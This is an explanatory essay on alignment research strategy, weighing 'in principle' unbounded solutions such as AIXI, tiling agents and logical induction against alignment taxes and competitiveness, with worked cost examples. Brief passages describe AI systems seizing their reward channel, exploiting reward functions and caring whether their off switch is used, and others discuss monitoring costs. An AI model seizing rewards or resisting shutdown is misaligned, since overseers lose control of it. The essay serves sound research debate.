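# Solving AI Alignment in Principle First and Cutting the Cost Later

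## What does it mean to solve a problem in principle, and what is an alignment tax?

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, even when they cannot check its work. Researchers develop methods for training a system, monitoring it while it runs, and checking what it produces. Almost all of these methods use computing power or staff time, cause delays, or make the system less useful. Researchers broadly agree that these drawbacks matter eventually, since a method protects nobody until someone uses it. They disagree about how early the drawbacks should influence the research.

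Suppose a company sells a model that writes software, and each answer costs one cent. Its engineers discover that nine more runs of the model, each looking for a different kind of hidden fault, catch every piece of dangerous code before it reaches a customer. These checks raise the cost of an answer from one cent to ten. One engineer might consider the safety problem solved apart from some minor work, while another might consider it unsolved because a rival will keep selling unchecked answers at a tenth of the cost. To settle their disagreement, they would need to know what kind of cost the checks add and whether more work could reduce it.

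### Three grades of "in principle"

An in-principle solution is a fully specified procedure that someone can argue or prove to be safe, however many resources it needs to run. Fully specifying the procedure is the harder half. *Unbounded analysis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with chess. If a theorist proposes that a chess program should play the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", a programmer could write the code that draws the board and reads the opponent's moves, but not the code that chooses a move, because nobody has explained how to compute ideal goodness. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess, by contrast, described a search through every legal continuation of the game. The number of continuations is finite because the rules end a game that goes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Any competent programmer could write that program, though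 no computer could finish running it.

Shannon's search is an unbounded solution, meaning that it works if given unlimited computing power, or at least more than any physical machine could supply. This is the weakest sense of solving a problem "in principle", and according to the Alignment Forum, alignment as a whole has not been solved even in this sense. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benign AI if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Researchers who take this approach therefore look for unbounded solutions to parts of the problem. They can never run the code, and they accept that they will miss some mistakes that a test would expose.

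A more demanding standard for solving a problem in principle requires a procedure that runs on real machines when the task is small, even if the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the task. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides on a small part of the argument, had this limitation at first. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original 2018 proposal assumed the honest debater could simulate other AI systems for an exponential number of steps. In their version, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number.

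Other methods run today on tasks of realistic size but cost too much for most users. The ten-cent answer is one example. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied another, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers so that a second model can read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model also used more computing for each answer. The paper calls this extra expense a "monitorability tax", and a developer could pay it now without further research.

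### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computer scientists describe how the resources a procedure needs grow with the size of the task, written *n*. For a code checker, *n* might be the number of functions in a program, and for a debate, it might be the number of steps in an argument. Growth is polynomial if the resources needed rise as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and exponential if they multiply by a fixed factor each time *n* rises by one, as 2ⁿ does.

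| Task size *n* | Steps at *n*² | Steps at 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ divided by *n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about 10 |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 450 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the polynomial procedure finishes the largest of these tasks in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while the exponential one takes about 40 trillion years.

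To apply the last column to the software company, suppose that its unchecked model needs *n*² steps and the checked one needs 2ⁿ. At size 10, the checked model needs about ten times as many steps, which matches the overhead in the example. Engineers who tried the method only on programs of that size could not tell from that number alone whether the overhead was a constant factor or would grow exponentially. They would have to measure it at several sizes or prove something about its growth.

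If the factor of ten is constant, so that checking takes 10*n*² steps instead of *n*² at every size, ordinary engineering can reduce it. The company can write faster code, train a small model to do the checking, or check only the riskiest answers. The same effort achieves very little against exponential growth. If a procedure that takes *n*² steps becomes a thousand times faster, it can handle tasks about 32 times as large in the same time. If the procedure takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speedup raises the maximum task size by only about ten units, for example from 50 to 60, and another thousandfold speedup raises it to 70. Avoiding exponential growth requires a different procedure with a slower growth rate, like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied for debate. Such a procedure may not exist for some problems.

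Cheaper chips lower the cost of a checked answer but not its cost relative to an unchecked one, even when checking multiplies the cost by a constant factor. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, the company's checked answer costs one cent, but an unchecked answer costs a tenth of a cent. A rival that skips the checks can still produce answers at a tenth of the company's cost.

Treating polynomial procedures as practical and exponential ones as impractical is a rule of thumb with odd exceptions. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares a procedure that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes *n* to the power of 10,000. The exponential procedure takes fewer steps until *n* passes roughly 31 trillion. Such cases are rare enough in practice that complexity theorists treat "polynomial" as "efficient". Aaronson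 adds a property that matters for any safety method built in stages: a polynomial procedure that calls another polynomial procedure is still polynomial, whereas one exponential stage makes the whole procedure exponential. The rule also ignores differences that matter commercially. A tenfold overhead is trivial to a complexity theorist but could ruin a company that has to pay for it.

### The alignment tax

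The cost of a safety method is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. This may include money, developers' time, computing or lost performance. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". In the best case LessWrong describes, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. In the worst, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, and the only choices left are an unaligned system or none.

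Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does at some task than an unaligned one would. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it, which was about nine months for GPT-3.

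A developer pays the development tax once for each model, and Leike notes that most of it does not depend on the model's size. The running cost recurs. The company in the example pays nine extra cents on every answer, which comes to $90 million over a billion answers. If the company could halve the checking by adding $20 million of research to its development tax, it would save $45 million in running costs on those billion answers.

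Performance taxes are the easiest to measure, although researchers do not all measure the same thing. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The test had 121,305 items in many languages. After post-training, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 got 14.5% of the items wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 2.9% right that it had previously missed. The study reports the net loss of 11.6 percentage points as the alignment tax. But post-training teaches a model much besides safe behaviour, so this figure does not isolate the effect of safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tries to isolate that effect. It defines "safety cost" as the usefulness a model loses, because of safety training, on harmless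 requests that it should answer. It also notes that earlier work used "safety tax" more narrowly, to mean lost reasoning ability. Percentages from these studies are therefore not comparable.

Some researchers think that the tax can fall below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as its main example. Researchers developed RLHF partly for safety, and every leading company adopted it because it made models much more useful. One reader replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a company that told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm would probably get an even more capable model. Another reader said that alignment work may well make AI more useful on average, but that the nearest safe form of very powerful AI may still be much harder to build than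 the nearest dangerous form.

Much of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. RLHF has a negative tax relative to a raw text predictor. Another baseline is the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system anyone could build without regard to alignment. The tax on performance cannot be negative relative to this benchmark, because its builder would have used every safety technique that improved it. The unaligned benchmark is the relevant baseline for a company worried about a less careful rival.

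### Turning lost performance into extra computing

Lost points on a test are hard to compare with computing costs, so Leike proposed converting the lost points into extra computing. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z on a task and the aligned model scores less. If the aligned model needs T% more computing per answer than before to reach Z, the alignment tax on that task is T%.

One simple way to use the extra computing is "best of *n*", where the model writes *n* answers and some scoring method picks the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two answers to catch up, it uses 200% of the original computing, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example was a model that needs the best of four on 10% of its tasks. Those tasks use 4 × 10% = 40% of the original computing and the rest use 90%, for a total of 130% and a tax of 30%. The post first put this tax at 40%, and a reader pointed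 out that the calculation left out the other tasks. If a share *p* of tasks needs *n* answers and the rest need one, the tax is *p* × (*n* − 1), not counting the computing used for scoring.

The same formula applies to the company's checker. Ten runs on every answer is a tax of 900%. If the company could tell in advance which tenth of its answers were risky and check only those, the tax would fall to 90%, and an answer would cost 1.9 cents on average. This saving depends on a cheap, reliable way to identify the risky answers, and any dangerous answer it missed would go unchecked.

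Leike's conversion works only if more computing can recover the lost performance. A model that refuses a legitimate request may refuse it four times out of four. The tax on such a task has no finite percentage, which puts it at the maximum end of LessWrong's scale. The conversion is also harder to apply to an exponential method, because the tax is different for every size of task.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

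Christiano distinguished between finding ways to pay an alignment tax and reducing it. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives two examples of the first approach: persuading individual developers to pay the tax and helping groups of developers coordinate to pay it. The tax can be reduced by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described part of AI policy work as improving the ability to pay such technical costs.

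For the software company, paying the tax might mean a law or an industry agreement that requires every seller to check its code, so that no rival can offer the one-cent answer. Reducing the tax would mean getting the same protection from one extra run instead of nine. The two responses can be combined. Buyers and regulators who would never accept a tax of 900% might accept 50%, which would give researchers a target. This wouldn't work for an exponential method on large tasks, because beyond a certain size no budget could cover the cost, even if a law required the method.

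Some researchers think the field should first find a safe procedure, however inefficient, and make it more efficient later. Others think a procedure must be competitive from the start, meaning efficient enough that its users do not fall behind those who skip it.

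## Why look for a safe method that nobody could afford to run?

The best-known argument for leaving efficiency until later comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, in 2000. In his Alignment Forum entry on what he calls the methodology of unbounded analysis, he claims that anyone who cannot write a program to solve a problem, even for a computer with unlimited power, is confused about what solving it involves. If you cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, he argues, you certainly cannot solve it with a limited amount. He concludes that researchers should clear up the confusion first, by looking for solutions to parts of the alignment problem that assume unlimited computing power.

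In a 2015 post for MIRI, Nate Soares, then its executive director, imagined programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The computer could search through an enormous number of programs and keep the ones that correctly predict its sensor readings. But those programs output only predicted readings, and the computer needs to count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in each predicted outcome. Even with a larger computer, nobody knew how to build a model of the world that would allow this, or one that would still identify diamond after the computer learned that atoms consist of smaller particles.

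Yudkowsky expected a long delay between an unbounded solution and a usable one. In an email published in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he used an AI's off switch as an example. Researchers would first recognise that nobody knew how to stop an AI from caring whether someone used the switch. They would then solve that problem in unbounded form, and only "much later" find a version that worked with real machine learning.

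### Does an unbounded failure rule out a bounded success?

Yudkowsky's second step is valid for a problem with a fixed statement. Any program that runs on a real machine would also run on an unlimited one, so a bounded solution is also an unbounded solution. Therefore, if nobody knows an unbounded solution, nobody knows a bounded one.

This does not settle which of the two to look for first. An engineer might find a bounded solution by experiment, without studying the unbounded problem. The step also holds only if the bounded and unbounded versions pose the same problem, and a real task is often narrower than the ideal one. The software company in the earlier example needs to catch the dangerous faults that its own model tends to produce, and it can do that without a definition of harmless code for every possible program. The general problem might be unsolvable even with unlimited computing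 power, while the company's problem has a solution that takes little computing power.

Defenders of the method can reply that a narrow task may leave out something important. Soares described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating by itself. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio signals. Soares expected the same kind of surprise, on a larger scale, from searches more capable than people. So the narrower task avoids the argument only if its designers have good reason to think they have included everything that matters.

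### What happened with chess

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork. He correctly concluded that it hid a human player. He also argued that no machine could play chess, and he thought his argument amounted to a mathematical proof. In a calculation by Charles Babbage's proposed engine, each step would follow necessarily from the one before. But Poe wrote that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and he argued that the opponent's free choice would interrupt any sequence of moves fixed in advance.

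Poe had missed that a machine does not need to know which move the opponent will make, because it can consider all of them. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper showed this with an exhaustive search, which labels each possible ending as a win, draw or loss and works backwards, assuming at each position that the player to move will choose the best result available. The paper also described a practical substitute, which looks only some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces.

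It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning. Once a program has found a good move, it can abandon any alternative as soon as it finds one reply that makes the alternative worse than that move. This gives the same answer as checking every reply. If each player has 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces 729 million final positions. With the best moves tried first, pruning reduces this to about 54,000. The number still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, so pruning never made Shannon's full search practical.

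The chess case supports Yudkowsky's claim about confusion, since it is hard to imagine Poe making progress on a practical chess program while he believed that machines could not choose between moves. The case is weaker evidence about how to organise research. Shannon published the unbounded and bounded methods together, so there was no long period in which theorists worked on ideal chess alone. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon's main advantage over Poe was the general theory of computation that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had developed in between. He also concedes that Poe might have discovered search by building a machine that checked whether moves were legal and trying to extend it, though he suspects that working on a whiteboard would have been quicker. Deep Blue also had a narrower task than playing perfect chess, since it only had to beat a human.

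### AIXI

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how the environment works and discards those that contradict its observations. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

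Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. One action earns 1 point if the shorter program is correct, another earns 5 points if the longer one is correct, and both earn nothing otherwise. Their expected rewards are 8/9 and 5/9 of a point, so AIXI takes the first action. The real calculation covers infinitely many programs and all future actions. No computer could carry it out exactly, even with unlimited power, but a programmer can write versions that limit the length and running time of the programs considered.

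A real agent is part of the world, but AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, exchanging only observations, rewards and actions with it. The theory therefore doesn't cover actions that would damage the agent's own hardware. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also doesn't consider environments containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses.

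AIXI solved the problem of maximising reward, not the problem of alignment, and alignment researchers mainly used it as an exact example of an unsafe agent. Critics could show that it would try to take control of the channel that delivers its reward, and its defenders could not reply that they had meant something else. Yudkowsky considers this a turning point for the field. On the practical side, Soares reported that DeepMind's founders had counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, part of the same body of theory, among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. They did not try to build AIXI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report to which Hutter and Legg contributed, still treats this theory as a well-understood endpoint for machine intelligence.

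### Tiling agents

The tiling agents problem is how an AI could build a successor, or rewrite itself, and be justified in expecting the result to keep the same goals. The successor must be able to do the same, like one tile laid after another. An improved successor will make choices that its maker could not have predicted, so the maker has to approve it on general grounds. MIRI's researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

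They studied the problem with agents that act only on mathematical proof. Suppose an agent and its successor use the same axioms, T, and each takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the first agent needs the principle that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe. But according to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So if T contained the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, which would make the principle useless. An agent can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

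Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, along with some partial ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that two of their constructions produce an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and the agents' power to prove things never falls below a set level. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still described the results as limited, since they covered agents that aim for an acceptable outcome but not agents that look for the best one. The paper also describes the opposite danger, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

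One of the reviewers Soares replied to in 2016 suggested an easier solution. Engineers could add enough extra axioms at the start to cover any finite number of successors, such as ten. Soares agreed that this helps "in a sense", but said that nobody at MIRI planned to run such agents. The researchers wanted to understand why the best available models of reasoning broke down when applied to themselves, and extra axioms do not explain that, even if they would satisfy someone with a narrow task.

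Little of practical use has followed. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related principle in HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs, but a reviewer noted that they had not yet tried it on a self-modifying program. Soares reported that the follow-up was slow because HOL needed more development. Theoretical work has continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle and proposes two that avoid it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the 2013 work as a precursor to its results on AI systems that modify themselves.

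### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any other truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed an algorithm for reasoners that have not had time to work out every consequence of what they know.

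Their algorithm works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are all the trading strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits not yet calculated. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many other desirable properties follow from the same rule. For example, the algorithm learns to predict patterns before it can prove them, and it comes to treat its future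 probabilities as reliable without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

Unlike AIXI, this algorithm would run on an ordinary computer with enough time, but its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to decide what is worth thinking about. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. One of MIRI's reviewers made a similar complaint about earlier work on the same problem, which took exponential time because it involved listing all possible proofs. Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning were not computable at all, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. So far, the algorithm has mainly led to more theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on it, calls it the "crown jewel"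 of research on logical uncertainty.

### How the method goes wrong

In his entry, Yudkowsky warns that a theorist using his method can accidentally assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, an agent with unlimited computing could approve its successor by simulating everything the successor would ever do. But an exact simulation needs a simulator larger than the thing it simulates, so every successor would have to be weaker than its maker, and the problem was about agents that improve. He thinks a paper that is too easy to write is a sign of this mistake. The remedy is to state exactly what the solution lacks and make it a new requirement, in this case that the agent must approve its successor without predicting each action.

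Theorists can also hide the hard part in an undefined term. AIXI doesn't account for its own hardware, and someone trying to fix this might define an action's value as the expected reward plus a term for any effects on the agent itself. Nobody can write that program until someone explains how to calculate the second term.

The third weakness is that nobody can run the code. In his 2016 email, Yudkowsky recalled that he and Fallenstein had analysed Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for the off-switch problem and found that it "completely failed to work". In the same year, an outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem in another MIRI paper, and a colleague of Soares had to publish clarifications. Researchers later found an error in a published theorem on debate. Careful readers caught these problems, but nobody can run experiments on an unbounded method to find the ones that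 readers miss. One of Soares's reasons for the HOL project was that writing an idea as code can reveal problems that are not obvious on paper.

### Outside criticism and MIRI's replies

MIRI called much of this work "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) ranks it among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with help from eight academics and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to the output of an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. More tentatively, it concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work it might fund. The advisers thought the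 work especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and which every leading AI system relies on ten years later.

This test was not definitive, because MIRI had predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, and it had not yet written a paper on logical induction, which it considered its best result. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. The following year, it awarded $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it did so largely because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

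Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment in 2017 after more than 100 hours of discussion and study. He agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfying account of how an AI should reason and that people should worry about an AI they did not understand. But he could not find a case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work, and at about 10% after allowing for that other work. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which fitted existing technology and did not require theorists to foresee every problem. He still wanted some funders to support MIRI's research, since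 few others were doing it.

One of Dewey's doubts was that, to make an unbounded method practical, engineers would have to replace it with an approximation, which might lose the properties that made the original safe. He had not gathered evidence on how often this happens. Alpha-beta pruning is reassuring because it gives exactly the same answer as the search it replaces. Shannon's piece-counting substitute is less reassuring because it can choose a losing move. That is acceptable in a game but may not be in a system that has to be safe every time.

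Soares replied to Dewey that basic theory helps designers even if they never run it, just as probability theory helps people who build learning systems. He compared early mistakes in AI design to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security faults. He also denied that MIRI expected a powerful AI to be free of bugs or provably safe. In his 2016 comments, he traced the dispute with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two beliefs. He thought aligning a powerful AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they expected, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

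### MIRI's account of its own record

MIRI tested the second belief. From 2017, its main effort was to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on the training methods behind neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His verdict concerned this project, which aimed at practical systems, though it is sometimes mistaken for a verdict on the earlier work on tiling agents and logical induction.

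MIRI's later judgement of the theoretical work was mostly about time. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that it would prioritise policy and public communication. One reader objected that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem, too few to show that it could not be solved. In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. By December, MIRI was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". An employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) viewed the team more favourably, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of AI agents.

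These statements show the risk of acting on the claim that people who lack an unbounded solution are confused, though none of them retracts it. MIRI made Agent Foundations its main research programme in 2013, and 11 years later there was still no unbounded solution to alignment for engineers to make efficient.

### Infinite computing as a way to choose problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defends the assumption of unlimited computing on different grounds in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020). He compares research to planning a drive across the United States, where the hard parts should shape the plan. Someone with a petrol car can choose a route without worrying about filling stations, which are everywhere, but someone with an electric car has to plan around charging points. Wentworth treats a problem as easy if more computing power and data would solve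 it, because both are becoming more plentiful. He then asks what would still go wrong if an AI could predict its data as well as possible. In the software company's case, an AI that perfectly predicted which programs human reviewers would approve could still produce dangerous code, because reviewers miss things.

A commenter replied that some failures appear only when computing is unlimited. For example, hostile hypotheses that no real system would consider might influence certain theoretical methods of prediction. Wentworth answered that removing a limit on computing can never make a problem harder, since any solution that worked within the limit still works without it. Researchers do not have to use the exotic methods. If one method fails with unlimited computing, the method may just be bad, but if every known method fails, the problem is probably hard.

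This defence requires less of theory than Yudkowsky's, because Wentworth uses the unlimited case to decide what to work on and does not need anyone to turn an unbounded algorithm into a practical one. But it does need computing to become cheap enough, and whether that happens depends on how quickly the computation a method needs grows with the size of the task. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. That would make many polynomial methods practical, but a method that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle tasks only about 33 units larger than before, even though both kinds of method would count as easy under Wentworth's test.

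## Why demand a low cost from the start?

Wentworth counts a problem as easy if more computing power would solve it. Paul Christiano asked for more in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), where he wrote that anyone who expects more computing power to make alignment easy should at least be able to explain how. A precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal that others could examine now. He also wanted researchers to consider cost from the outset, because if cost doesn't matter, a company can trivially avoid building an unsafe AI by building something like a spreadsheet instead.

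### Secure, competitive and scalable

Two of Christiano's three requirements for alignment methods are that they be secure and scalable. A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary controls the system's surroundings. He did not expect any AI to perform well under those conditions, but he hoped it would never respond to a bad input by trying to hurt people. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning system becomes more powerful. This requirement probably rules out hand-written reward functions, because a capable enough system will exploit any difference between the function and what its engineers wanted.

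A competitive method produces a system about as capable and efficient as the best anyone could build by any means. The method needs little extra data or computation and no extra engineering for each new task, and it leaves developers free to use whatever techniques their rivals use.

The requirements affect one another. If a method is not scalable, researchers have to keep repairing it as AI improves, and the repairs make it less competitive. The software company from the earlier example could lower the cost of its checks relative to the cost of its main model by keeping the checking model the same size as the main model grew, but the small checker might eventually miss the larger model's faults.

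Christiano thought that most research programmes were very unlikely to meet all three requirements. He considered it almost hopeless to find a method that met them by following MIRI's approach. He still saw a need for theory, since he doubted that anyone could convincingly analyse advanced AI systems with existing concepts.

### Coordination and uncertainty

Christiano's main practical argument is that nobody can adopt an uncompetitive method unilaterally, because whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems. Laws could require safer methods, but Christiano called even domestic enforcement "a huge headache". A country that restrained its own AI industry could also fall behind a less careful one. He expected society to accept some cost for safety, but thought a higher cost would make agreement harder to reach. On this argument, any reduction in cost helps, even if some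 cost always remains.

His other argument is that researchers can often tell in advance whether a method is plausibly competitive, but find it much harder to tell how far an uncompetitive method falls short. Suppose a method is safe only for AI systems that never plan more than an hour ahead. Its users would clearly be at a disadvantage, but nobody could say whether it was 5% or a factor of 100 without knowing which future products will depend on longer plans. Christiano thought that researchers in this position too easily conclude that things will probably be fine, and that a strict requirement would guard against this. He added that a method compatible with every technique people can foresee is more likely to work with techniques that nobody has foreseen.

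This second argument is strongest for methods that no one has implemented yet. Once engineers can run a method on systems of several sizes, they can measure its overhead and see how it changes. Uncertainty about future overhead can also lead researchers to make the opposite mistake and reject a method whose overhead would later have become low.

### A share that falls towards zero

Christiano stated the competitive requirement precisely. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment, including research and running costs, fell towards zero as AI systems became more powerful. The cost of alignment may keep rising, but it has to rise more slowly than the cost of the system itself.

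The table compares three hypothetical methods. *C* is the computing a system would use without any safety method, and each percentage is a method's overhead, the extra computing it needs as a share of *C*.

| Overhead | Extra computing | *C* = 100 | *C* = 10,000 | *C* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *C* ÷ 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Growing | *C* × √*C* ÷ 100 | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| Shrinking | 20 × √*C* | 200% | 20% | 2% |

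Only the shrinking method meets the criterion. Its extra computing rises a hundredfold across the table, from 200 units to 20,000, while the system's own computing rises ten-thousandfold. On the smallest system, though, it adds the most computing of the three methods and the growing method adds the least, so a company that chose by current computing needs would pick the method that later becomes unaffordable. Christiano's criterion therefore allows a method that needs a lot of extra computing today, provided someone can show why its share of the total will fall.

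The overhead from a fixed cost shrinks as models grow. If people write the same 10,000 training examples for every model, their pay becomes a smaller share of the budget. The overhead from checking every answer shrinks only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the cost of producing the answer.

### A toy problem and a dispute about order

Two years later, Christiano applied the requirement to a simple theoretical problem in *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019). He imagined a magic box called Opt. Given a program that scores strings of *n* zeros and ones, Opt returns the highest-scoring string. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ runs of the scoring program, but Opt uses only as much computation as *n* runs. For strings of 100 digits, this means the equivalent of 100 runs instead of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Since a string can encode a program, Opt is a rough stand-in for machine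 learning, which also searches for programs that score well.

Someone could build a powerful unaligned AI by using Opt twice. The first use finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a channel that delivers rewards. The second finds a strategy that earns high rewards according to those predictions. Like AIXI, the system might try to seize the reward channel. Christiano used this design as an unaligned benchmark and asked whether anyone could build an equally competent aligned AI with little overhead. Ideally, he wanted the overhead to fall to zero for more complex models, but he would accept a constant factor, a standard the first method in the table would also meet.

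Christiano's own main proposal, iterated amplification, trains a series of AI systems in which people or copies of earlier systems help to oversee the next. A long series would require many uses of Opt, so the aligned AI would fall behind the benchmark. He noted that this might not happen if each system were twice as large as the one before, because the whole series would then need only about twice the resources of the last system. For example, strings of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 digits total 127 digits. But he thought a solution would more likely avoid anything like amplification.

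In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested that researchers first aim for an aligned AI that is not competitive, and may use far more data or many more calls to Opt, before trying to reduce its cost. If they failed, this would be fairly strong evidence that a competitive version was impossible or beyond their abilities. If someone proposed a candidate and nobody could decide whether it was aligned, that would be useful to know too.

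Christiano asked what would count as a solution if cost did not matter, and whether it would be enough to imitate a human and run the imitation quickly. Dai guessed it would not, because the imitation might have selfish goals. Christiano thought such questions were worth studying but not a top priority, since he did not expect their difficulties to resemble those of the competitive problem. He was willing to consider methods with a polynomial slowdown, but thought it was probably a mistake to drop the low-cost requirement altogether.

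Dai's reasoning about failure is sound, because any competitive aligned AI would also solve the easier problem. Christiano doubted how much researchers would learn from success, since a fast imitation of a human, even a trustworthy one, would not show them how to control the much stranger strategies that Opt might find. His concession on polynomial slowdown was also large, because the method in the table with growing overhead is polynomial, and its overhead reaches 1,000%.

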